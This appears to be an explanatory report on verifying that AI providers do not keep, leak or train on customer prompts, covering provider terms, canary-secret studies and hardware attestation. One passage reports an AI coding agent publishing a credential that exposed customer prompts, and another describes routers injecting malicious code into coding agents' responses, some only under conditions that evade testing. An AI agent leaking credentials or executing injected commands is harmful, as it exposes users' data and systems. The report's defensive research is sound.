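# Verifying remotely that an AI provider did not keep or train on your data

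## What do AI providers promise about customer data, and what would it take to check?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models that run on machines the customer never sees. A customer sends a prompt (a question, a contract to summarise, some source code) over the internet and gets a response. The provider, the company that runs the model and receives the data, usually promises its business customers not to store the prompt, not to train its models on it, or to delete it on request.

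The customer cannot directly confirm any of this, because the response looks the same whether the provider discarded the prompt immediately or stored it for ten years. Remote verification means seeking technical evidence of what happened to the data, using methods from computer security, cryptography and statistics. What that evidence can show depends on exactly what the providers have promised and where in their systems a copy could be made.

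### The path of one prompt

When a law firm sends a draft merger agreement to a model, the request may first reach an intermediary, such as a cloud platform that resells several models or a router that forwards each request to the cheapest one. The intermediary normally handles the request in readable form, so it can keep a copy, and its terms apply in addition to the provider's. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for reselling models, the customer picks a retention mode. AWS's *Data retention* warns that even with `store=false`, Amazon can still keep a copy for safety review that the customer cannot retrieve. Only the mode `none` prevents this.

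Even when customers connect directly to a provider, a third party may handle the traffic. For requests to its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses the network firm Cloudflare to decrypt the traffic inside the region.

The prompt then reaches the model server, which turns the text into arrays of numbers before it computes an answer. Providers often keep these arrays temporarily so that later requests with the same opening run faster. Because the arrays are derived from the prompt, keeping them is a form of retention. OpenAI may keep them, encrypted, on the machine that did the work for up to 24 hours. By default, Google caches customer data in memory and, on some models, writes the arrays to durable storage when memory runs short, for at most 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

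Meanwhile, automated classifiers score the exchange for signs of misuse, and the provider writes prompts, responses and scores to an abuse-monitoring log. Features that need to store data create further copies of saved conversations, uploaded files and queued batch jobs. If the model calls an outside tool, part of the prompt leaves the provider's systems. Some of the provider's own tools also keep records. Google keeps query logs for up to three days when a customer lets the model use Google Search, and it keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days when the model uses Google Maps. Customers can't turn off either kind of storage.

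Engineers at any large service also make copies that product pages don't list individually, such as crash dumps, error traces and backups. A backup made on Monday still contains data the provider deleted on Tuesday. Customer data may finally reach a training set, when someone selects records from the logs, filters them and merges them into a larger collection used to train a model. After training, a customer's merger agreement has a faint influence on billions of numbers in the model, and no single file in the model contains the agreement.

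### Three promises, all of them negative

"Not retained" means that after answering, the provider doesn't keep the prompt, the response, or anything derived from them. "Not trained on" means that the text never influenced a model. "Deleted on request" means that the provider kept a copy but promises to delete it when asked.

A promise not to store data is separate from a promise not to train on it. A provider can keep every prompt for 30 days and train on none of them, which is roughly the standard arrangement for business customers. It could in principle also train on a prompt as it arrives and discard the text at once, which a narrowly worded storage clause would not forbid. Deletion is much harder after training, because erasing the log does not change the model. The exact wording also matters. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, points out that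 OpenAI's assurance about who can review content concerns its "personnel", and that automated systems still process everything.

All three promises have the same logical form. The first means that for every storage location s in the provider's systems, and every time t after the response, s holds no copy of the prompt at t. Finding a copy at a single pair (s, t) would refute the promise, but no single observation can confirm it, because each observation covers only a few pairs and the promise covers all of them. The promise about training replaces "every storage location" with "every training run", and the promise about deletion covers every time after the deletion request instead of after the response.

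Even showing that the provider broke its promise takes some work. If a stranger obtains the law firm's agreement, the leak may have come from the provider, the intermediary, an outside tool, or somebody at the firm.

Confirming a promise not to keep or train on customer data requires a complete account of what the provider did, covering either all the code that handled the prompt or all the data that entered a model. If the account is complete and does not show the prompt being stored or trained on, as the case may be, the provider kept that promise. Most of the technical difficulty is in showing that the account is complete.

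### Current terms and their exceptions

OpenAI has not trained on data from its API (the interface that connects business software to its models) since March 2023, unless the customer opts in. By default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties. Approved customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing them. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI committed to offering ZDR for its most capable models as well.

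OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) does not cover saved conversations, agents, uploaded files, batch jobs or fine-tuning. An account with ZDR switched on can still leave data in these features until the customer deletes it. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, whatever retention arrangement the customer has. OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content.

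Anthropic's terms have a similar structure but different retention periods. Under the Legacy ZDR (zero data retention) arrangement described in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores no prompts or responses at rest after it returns the answer. Some features are exceptions. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from code execution for up to 30 days, and files until the customer deletes them or they expire. The API may not block these features, so a developer who uses one may leave the ZDR arrangement without seeing an error message. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years. Anthropic also tells customers in its privacy centre that it keeps safety classifier results under ZDR. These results are derived from customers' prompts.

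Google promises not to train on customer data without permission. To get zero retention, the customer must turn off caching, avoid certain search tools and set `store` to false on one interface where it defaults to true. Zero retention may not be available for some advanced models. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models in its cloud, promises that OpenAI does not see the prompts. If Microsoft's monitoring detects signs of abuse, Microsoft may store a sample of prompts and responses for review, by its own employees if necessary. Approved customers can have the storage and human review turned off, but automated review may continue.

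Nearly all of these exceptions come from safety monitoring, legal duties, or features that need to store data to work. Finding a stored copy therefore doesn't prove alone that the provider broke its promise, because an exception may allow the copy, and only the provider knows which of its classifiers fired.

### The 2026 dispute over retention

Safety monitoring became a commercial dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required every customer of these models to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, a person may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, each unremarkable alone, in the hope that one gets through. The document also limits human access to a small group of approved reviewers and describes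 a tamper-proof log of every access.

The rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements for the new models, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the research firm Forrester. Older models kept their existing terms. In an October report for Fortune, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) quotes an adviser who saw an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. The deeper fear in the report is about training. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that customers give providers their knowledge as well as their money in exchange for intelligence, though he is hardly a neutral witness, since Microsoft sells its own models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic deny training on enterprise data, and Forlini reports no case of either doing so. The security experts in the article worry that a provider could learn in subtler ways,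 from how customers work, without training on their text. Both companies do collect metadata about business use, as Tom's Hardware reported in September in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, but little information is available on exactly what it contains.

OpenAI used its August statement to set itself apart and to preview Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system meant to work across requests without giving OpenAI staff the text. Anthropic replied with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a system that can put the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls and sends alerts to the customer's own staff. In the same document, Anthropic maintains that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. According to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic is offering eligible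 customers zero data retention on the Fable models for a limited time, until the new system reaches them.

Despite their quarrel, the two companies both hold that some misuse is visible only over time, and both have moved towards keeping logs in the customer's own storage. The customer can inspect those logs, but they are not, on their own, evidence of whether the provider kept another copy.

The documents can also disagree with each other. In June 2026, AWS said that prompts to Fable 5 on Bedrock were shared with Anthropic and kept for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the retained data stays inside Amazon's environment. The arrangement most likely changed in between, but a customer could not have learned when from the model's answers.

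### A promise that a court suspended

A provider can also be unable to keep a promise it wants to keep. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. In May 2025, the federal court in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and days later refused to narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. As a result, OpenAI kept deleted chats that users could previously have expected to disappear from its systems within 30 days.

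OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or ZDR traffic, which left nothing to preserve. According to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that Judge Ona Wang filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. TechRound, quoting the order, adds that OpenAI must also keep preserving data linked to more than 90 websites that the plaintiffs had flagged. OpenAI said in its October 2025 update that the saved records were locked away and that only a small legal and security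 team could access them.

The episode shows how a promise to delete data later differs from a promise never to store it. A court can stop the deletion, but it has no old data to seize if the provider never stored any. OpenAI's ZDR customers again had to take its word that it had not stored their data.

### Contracts, settings pages and audits

A contract gives the customer a remedy for a breach but does nothing to reveal one, so a customer who doesn't know that the provider kept a copy of their data won't sue over it.

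Several providers also let customers check their retention settings. Microsoft documents how a customer can "verify" that storage for abuse monitoring is off by opening the technical view of its account and looking for an entry named `ContentLogging` with the value `false`. AWS returns the current retention mode to anyone with the right key, and Anthropic shows the retention period in its console. These checks are worth doing because they catch a common failure, in which everyone believed an account had ZDR but it never did. But the values come from the provider's own control software, so the customer is still relying on the provider's promise.

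Independent audits go further. The usual one for cloud services is SOC 2, an examination defined by the American professional body for accountants. Management describes its system and controls, and an outside accountant tests those controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

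For a retention promise, the auditor might read the deletion policy, look at the configuration of the deletion job, and check a sample of records to see whether the job removed them on time. This provides more evidence than any customer can gather alone. But the company decides what the audit covers and may exclude its subcontractors, and the auditor works from samples and documents that the company supplies. The auditor doesn't search every disk for one customer's data, and a standard SOC 2 examination does not trace what went into a training run. A company's own account of its security programme, such as OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, which describes a round-the-clock incident team, is weaker evidence still because no outsider vouches for it.

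### Careless, breached and deceptive providers

The value of these assurances depends on what the customer is worried about. A careless provider intends to keep its promise but fails, for example because an engineer turns on verbose logging to diagnose a fault and forgets to turn it off, or because a new feature writes to a database that the deletion job does not cover. Audits are good at catching such mistakes, and nobody at the company is trying to hide them from the auditors.

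A provider may keep every promise about its own conduct while an intruder or a dishonest employee copies customer data as it passes through. The provider's sincere statements are then of little use, because it may not know about the copying. Shorter retention leaves less stored data to steal, but it does not protect against someone who reads the traffic live.

A deliberately deceptive provider can prepare for inspection. It can show the auditor a clean system while running a different one for customers. It can also try to recognise a customer's test data and handle it properly while keeping everything else. Evidence about such a provider is therefore useful only if the same evidence could not have appeared had the provider broken its promise. Nothing in the public record shows that a major provider behaves this way. Deception is still worth planning for, because evidence that is reliable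 for a deceptive provider is also reliable for a careless one and, mostly, for one that has been breached, whereas evidence that is reliable for those providers may not be reliable for a deceptive one.

### Hashes, signatures, weights and loss

That stronger kind of evidence relies on a few ideas from cryptography. A hash function H turns a file of any length into a short number, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint that lets anyone who has it recognise the exact file later.

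A signer produces a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed that exact text, but it doesn't prove that the text is true.

A commitment lets a provider fix data now and keep it secret until later. The provider picks a long random number r, computes c = H(r, x) for the data x, and publishes c. When it later reveals r and x, anyone can recompute c and check that x has not changed. Without r, an outsider could discover guessable data by hashing guesses until one matched. A provider that commits to its training data in January cannot swap the data undetected in June, but it could also have trained on other data that the commitment does not cover.

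The remaining ideas concern training. A language model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how badly it predicts a given text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × the sum over all tokens of ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The loss is about 2.3 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 10%, and about 0.7 if the probability is 50%. In one training step, the software computes the loss on a small batch of text and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: new weights = old weights − η × g, where g is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase in the loss, and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step a very large number of times, and engineers periodically save a copy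 of the weights, called a checkpoint.

Training on a text tends to lower a model's loss on it, so a low loss may be a sign that the model trained on that text, although a text full of stock phrases has a low loss anyway. Each training step is a calculation, so a checker with the data, the settings and two neighbouring checkpoints can repeat the steps between those checkpoints and compare the results.

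Researchers and companies have built several kinds of evidence from these parts. A traceable secret is a unique fake credential or link, placed in one prompt, that alerts its owner if anyone uses it. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code a protected machine is running. Membership inference tests statistically whether a given text was in a model's training data. Marked data is text its owner altered in advance to make this test more reliable. A training transcript records the data order, settings and checkpoints of a run so others can re-check it. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The table shows how these, along with contracts and audits, relate to the three promises.

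| Evidence | Not retained | Not trained on | Deleted on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and account settings | The provider's word, plus a list of exceptions | The provider's word | The provider's word, subject to court orders |
| Audit such as SOC 2 | Samples of how storage controls worked over a period | Normally outside the examination | Samples of how deletion jobs worked |
| Traceable secret | An alert shows that a copy escaped somewhere on the path; silence shows little | No direct bearing | A late alert shows that some copy survived, perhaps a thief's |
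| Remote attestation | Can show which code handled the prompt, and so whether that code could store it | Indirect: a prompt that cannot leave the machine cannot reach a training set | Does not cover copies from before or outside the protected machine |
| Membership inference and marked data | A positive result suggests that someone kept or reused the text | A positive result is statistical evidence of training; a clean one is weak | Can show that a model still reflects the text |
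| Training transcript with commitments | No bearing on logs | Can show what one run used, but not that no other run took place | Can support a claim that the provider retrained without the text |
| Proof of deletion or unlearning | No bearing on copies it does not name | Assumes that training took place | Can cover named copies or one named model, not unknown ones |

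## Can planted secrets reveal that a provider keeps or leaks prompts?

Customers can plant traceable secrets without the provider's help. For example, a customer can put the password to a decoy server in one prompt and nowhere else. Anyone who later tries that password must have got it from the prompt or a copy of it.

A planted secret should be something a reader would want to use, and using it should leave a record. One option is a web link containing a long random string, since the customer's server logs the time and network address of anyone who opens it. A login key for AWS, Amazon's cloud, is more tempting to thieves. The key works, but it opens an empty account in which AWS logs every action.

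For each secret, the tester records which prompt carried it, when it was sent, to which model, through which intermediary and under which privacy setting. An alert can then be matched to one record. Nobody can guess a long random string, so accidental alerts are very unlikely, but the tester has to keep the secrets out of their own email and shared documents, where a colleague or a link scanner might open them. The tester also has to use each secret only once, because an alert from a reused secret could have come from either of two routes.

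### Two million prompts

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, and his team ran this test from July to November 2026, sending nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services (Moore, *Three breaches, endless leaks*, 2026). Each secret appeared in exactly one request.

The team also tried to trace which companies each prompt passed through. It put the address of an image on Dragos's server into every request, so any system that loaded the image revealed its network address. It also sent slightly malformed requests. When an intermediary receives an error from the next company, it tends to wrap that error in one of its own, so the nested messages show the chain of companies. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it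 could not identify. McDaniel noted in *Dragos Canary Study* (2026) that one seller along the way added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

The most serious finding was that intruders were stealing prompts from at least three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest case, the intruder took a couple of hundred AWS keys that the team had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The stolen data included every request in those windows. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the intruder was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. If so, the copying happened before any retention setting could take effect.

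The thieves tried some keys within hours. They listed the account's storage, searched it for more passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense and tried to add their own users so they could come back. In total they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets from two providers turned up together, almost at once, on a single rented server, which suggests one intruder had broken into both. At the two providers with smaller thefts, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag.

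Prompts also leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace where the cheapest seller of a model gets the request, some sellers offered very low prices, switched on logging and read what came through. One person on a home broadband line in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to the decoy servers as administrator. The team also found a router quietly forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

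The finding most relevant to retention is that, between July and October, a Chinese AI laboratory's scraper opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to the laboratory's models. The share was about two-thirds among prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), so the marking gave no visible protection. Prompts sent to American hosting companies that resell the laboratory's models triggered the same scraper, usually two or three days later.

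### MiniMax's explanation

Moore did not name the laboratory, but Reuters identified it as MiniMax on 26 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026). MiniMax replied that a security system had automatically opened links from third-party API requests to scan them for threats, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). The company said it had since deleted the links and stopped the practice, and had found no evidence of full conversations leaking.

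Some of the evidence fits this account. In *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, the Korean journalist 송 (2026) described an email about MiniMax that the router OpenRouter sent to paying customers on 21 November. OpenRouter wrote that someone had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests finished, but nobody had used the AWS keys planted in the same research. A link scanner would ignore the keys, but a thief would have tried them, as the thieves at the three breached providers did.

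The delay is harder to explain as ordinary content filtering, because a filter that protects a live service would check a link as the prompt arrives. A scanner working through a backlog could open the link days later, but only if MiniMax had stored it. So even by the company's own account, it kept something derived from the prompt for roughly two to five days. Whether that broke a promise depends on the promise's wording. OpenRouter's definition of ZDR exempts mandatory safety processing, and MiniMax could argue that its scanner qualifies. MiniMax had earlier told StreamLake, a company that forwarded requests to it, that content moderation was on until 22 October and that it switched on ZDR afterwards. If that is accurate, ZDR was off at MiniMax's end while customers were marking their requests ZDR.

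Two other events remain unexplained. In one, somebody posted a prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, twenty-four days after the team sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, but the event shows only that they had the full link, which could have come from a log of links alone. The explanation may also be innocent, since staff investigating Dragos's complaint could have searched their records for the eight characters and pasted the match into a chat. Even then, people could still look up the link more than three weeks after the prompt was sent.

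The scraper stopped on 22 October. Afterwards, the researchers saw attempts to download private code collections mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. A link scanner would not obviously do this. MiniMax did not comment on these attempts or on the Feishu chat.

To find out which company on a path was responsible for an alert, a tester has to send similar prompts along paths that differ in one company at a time. The case against MiniMax depends on such a comparison, which OpenRouter included in its email. The links were opened in the same pattern whether requests reached MiniMax directly or through AtlasCloud, Novita or StreamLake, so MiniMax was the common element. The same test with other models at the same providers found nothing, with one exception. The comparison can't show whether the person or program that opened the links belonged to the company or had broken into it.

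### OpenRouter and the hosting companies respond

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its platform, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) and notified customers who might be affected. It also said the research had shown no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter included some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of proven violations. No one has said whether the three providers it removed are the three that intruders had breached.

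In their notices, the hosting companies reported different failures. Novita said a routing error had sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, and Phala reported an attacker on one of its servers. Atlas Cloud stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secret they had submitted as compromised.

Together AI, an American company that hosts open models, disclosed in *Security event* (2026) that customer prompts from June and July had leaked. Its staff had collected samples of prompts, with authorisation, for software testing and stored them in a private online repository. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects then published a credential that opened the repository. An intruder downloaded the samples and searched them for passwords and keys. Faisal reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*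 (2026) that five of the credentials in the samples were researchers' decoys.

Together's samples were a stored copy of customers' prompts, and its terms may have allowed it to collect them. According to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company has since made ZDR the default for new accounts, so before that a new customer had to ask for it. A secret in those samples could reveal the copy only once a thief used the secret. If the coding agent had not published the credential, the decoys would probably never have been used, even though Together would still have had the samples.

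### Intermediaries that use what they see

Seven months before Moore's report, *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) used planted secrets to test intermediaries. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and carried out every command that came back, as the blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* explains. The requests contained working AWS keys and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

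Of the 428 routers, 17 used a planted AWS key, and all 17 were free. One router emptied a planted wallet. Nine routers inserted malicious code into the answers. Customers would have trouble noticing this because no provider signs its responses in a way that lets customers detect changes.

The study also covers intermediaries whose operators may mean no harm. Some routers get their access to models through leaked keys or other people's badly secured relays, so the researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and set up weak relays as decoys. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with the leaked key. The relays handled two billion tokens of billed traffic, in which the researchers could see 99 of other people's credentials. A customer whose router uses such a relay has no contract with the relay's owner and probably doesn't know the relay exists.

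About 4% of the routers used an AWS key. This figure doesn't measure the share of traffic affected, and the sample came from the cheapest end of the market, so it can't be generalized to commercial services with named owners and paying business customers. It is also a lower bound on the share of these routers that kept or leaked prompts, since a router that stored every prompt but never used the keys would have passed. Liu and colleagues tested three defences that customers can run on their own machines. These can block a suspicious command or record what the router returned, but they can't show whether it kept a copy of the prompt.

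### How many prompts a test needs

An alert from a planted secret is fairly strong evidence that the provider kept or leaked the prompt. How much weight the absence of an alert deserves depends on how often people or programs use the secrets in the prompts they keep.

Suppose a provider keeps every prompt, and let q be the probability that someone uses the secret in a kept prompt while the customer is watching for alerts. One prompt then stays silent with probability 1 − q. If the prompts are independent of each other, n of them all stay silent with probability (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, so

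probability of at least one alert = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If someone uses one secret in 200 (q = 0.005) and n = 600, the result is about 95%. The table gives other cases.

| Chance q that someone uses a kept secret | 60 prompts | 600 prompts | 6,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each planted prompt has a small chance q of triggering an alert, about 3/q prompts give a 95% chance of at least one alert. Detecting a scraper like MiniMax's takes far fewer, because it opened about two-thirds of the links in marked prompts. At that rate, three prompts give a 96% chance.

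If none of the secrets planted in 600 prompts shows signs of use, a customer can say that a provider that kept everything, with q at 0.5% or more, would probably have been detected. This does not make the provider 95% likely to be honest, because that probability also depends on what the customer suspected beforehand. A customer who initially saw a 10% chance that the provider was keeping prompts and that someone was using one secret in 200 can lower that estimate to about 0.5%. If the customer instead suspected that the provider stores prompts but nobody ever uses them, q is zero and the estimate stays at 10% however many prompts the customer sends, because no secret would show signs of use whether or not the provider kept it.

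At most well-run providers, q is probably zero or very close to it. Few people have a reason to open a link from the abuse-monitoring logs that OpenAI keeps for ordinary business accounts. A customer who planted a thousand secrets through an ordinary account and a thousand through a ZDR account might well get no signal from either, even though the provider keeps only the prompts from the ordinary account.

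The formula also needs adjusting when a provider keeps only some prompts. If it keeps one in a hundred, as a company sampling traffic for tests might, and someone uses half the secrets in the sample, each prompt sent has a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 chance of having its secret used. The customer then needs about 600 prompts again.

Independence is the weaker assumption. The largest theft in Moore's study took everything during a few short windows and, as far as the planted keys showed, nothing outside them. Suppose such windows cover 1% of a month and the thief uses every key. A customer who sends 600 prompts in one minute has roughly a 1% chance of catching the theft, because the prompts all fall inside a window or all fall outside. If the customer sends them at random moments during the month instead, the chance is about 99.8%. Spreading the test over time, accounts and types of secret therefore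 matters at least as much as its size.

Some intermediaries also change their behaviour during a test. One router in Liu and colleagues' study began inserting malicious code only after 50 requests, and another did so only when the agent was running without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. Both routers tampered with code, but a router could hold off using stolen keys in the same way. A tester who sent it 40 prompts would then measure a q of zero.

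### Why an opened link is not proof of training

If a planted link is opened while the model is still answering, that may mean very little, since some services load images or fetch web pages to answer a prompt. If it is opened days later, or from a machine that has no part in answering, that is evidence that the prompt, or at least the link, was kept or leaked.

An alert doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the text, since a security scanner or a thief can open a link without training anything. Training can also happen without an alert, because software that assembles a training set can copy a prompt word for word without opening the link or trying the key. An alert is still indirectly relevant to training, because a company that has kept a prompt could train on it later. Detecting the training itself takes a different kind of planted text, the training canary, which the owner looks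 for in the finished model instead of in access logs.

### Routers and direct accounts

The widely repeated figure of two-thirds covers marked prompts to one laboratory's models, so it doesn't show that providers in general ignore most ZDR requests. Many of the routes in the study also ran through routers, resellers and marketplaces, where a ZDR mark means less than it does in a direct contract. The customer sets a flag in a request to the router, which uses it to choose among endpoints that it has labelled as ZDR. Companies further down the line may never receive the flag, and the customer has no agreement with them. A business with an approved ZDR arrangement at OpenAI or Anthropic deals with one company under written terms, so there are fewer places where its prompts could be kept or leaked.

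MiniMax says its scanner handled requests from third parties, so its direct customers may have been treated differently. Cornelißen also reports that one large American provider opened a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. Search services routinely fetch web pages and often fall outside ZDR terms, so this may have been permitted, but the link was evidently still stored somewhere. The study found little cause for alarm in the large providers' ordinary text services, which is weak evidence that they discard what they promise to discard.

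OpenRouter is adapting Moore's method to run such checks continuously, and it wants validation from providers before restoring ZDR status to any endpoint it removed. Regular testing should catch careless providers and many thieves. But dishonest providers will also learn to expect planted secrets, and they can then keep storing prompts without being caught if they make sure nobody opens the links.

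## How can hardware prove to a distant customer which code handles a prompt?

To catch a provider that stores prompts without using them, or to clear an honest one, a customer needs evidence about the machine that handles the prompt. Some processors can provide this evidence. They contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area isolated by hardware so that the machine's owner should not be able to read or change its memory. The processor also signs a statement of which program it loaded there, and a remote customer can check the signature before sending a prompt. Engineers call running a model this way confidential inference.

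### Keeping the machine's owner out

In an ordinary data centre, a program called the hypervisor divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor can read the memory of all of them, and so can an engineer or intruder who controls it. Encrypting network traffic and disks doesn't prevent this, because a processor needs data in readable form while processing it.

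Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. When the virtual machine starts, the processor generates a random key for it and encrypts whatever the machine writes to its private memory. The data is readable inside the chip, and the key never leaves it. The provider can't read the data the virtual machine is processing, but can shut the machine down at any time because the hypervisor still controls how much memory it gets and when it runs.

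Encryption alone would not stop the machine's owner from tampering with memory, for example by replacing an encrypted block with an older one. AMD's chips therefore keep a table of who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory and block the hypervisor from writing to protected pages, as *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains. Intel's chips attach an ownership mark to each 64-byte block. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), outside software that reads a protected block gets only zeros. If the software overwrites one, the processor detects the change when the virtual machine next reads the block and shuts the virtual machine down.

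A protected virtual machine normally reaches disks and network cards through memory that it deliberately shares with the host. The host can read anything there unless software inside the virtual machine encrypted it first. The hardware therefore protects the rest of the virtual machine's memory from outside access, but what data leaves depends on the program running inside.

### How the processor checks the GPU

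Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate chips, and a prompt has to cross a connection that the host controls to reach them. The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with a full confidential mode. NVIDIA publishes few details of this mode, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs its design from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages.

In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory and sets up a firewall against the host. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all of the roughly four million control addresses a host can query. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what those are for.

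The driver in the processor's TEE then agrees with the GPU on a shared secret, and both derive keys from it, with separate keys for each direction. To send a prompt, software in the TEE encrypts it and places it in unprotected memory, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it into its protected region. Both sides count the messages, so the host cannot replay an old one.

An encrypted link doesn't protect data if the chip at the other end is fake. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture and signs a certificate for it. Before using the GPU, software in the TEE follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with NVIDIA whether any have been revoked, and compares the GPU's signed measurements of its firmware and settings with NVIDIA's published values. If every check passes, the software can mark the GPU as ready.

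The customer normally deals with the processor's TEE and learns about the GPU through it. *C8s* (2026), a design for running many confidential machines together, treats the processor as the anchor of trust and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined statement. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) embeds the GPU's statement in the one the Intel processor signs, so one signature covers both.

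The largest models need several GPUs, but the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Protected traffic between GPUs therefore has to take a slower route through the host. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links.

### One attested request

Suppose the law firm from the earlier example wants to send its draft merger agreement to a model running in a TEE. Before it sends anything, the machine has started and the processor has measured what it loaded. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code and configuration. On Intel's chips, the processor hashes the first pages of memory one by one, and the startup software then adds later components, such as the operating system, to a running value:

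new value = SHA-384(old value, hash of the next component)

Each value depends on the one before it, so a component can add to the record but can't remove itself. Once the program in the TEE is running, it generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.

The firm's software first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The program in the TEE hashes the nonce together with its own public key and passes the hash to the hardware. The hardware then signs a statement containing the hash and the measurement. Intel calls this signed statement a quote, and AMD calls it an attestation report.

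The firm's software first checks the signature by following a chain of certificates to a root certificate from Intel or AMD that it already holds. It also checks that the chip's firmware is up to date and that debug mode, which would let the host look inside the TEE, is off. These checks expose a host that has no working TEE. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, notes that without attestation an attacker could run the workload unencrypted and claim otherwise.

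Next, the customer's software checks that the signed statement contains the nonce it sent, which blocks replay. A provider might run an approved program in March and save the signed statement, then switch in June to a program that records prompts and send new customers the March statement. The signature would still be valid, but the March statement can't contain a number that the customer chose in June.

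The software then compares the measurement with the value for a published build. This blocks substituted code, because the two won't match if the provider has changed even one line of the program.

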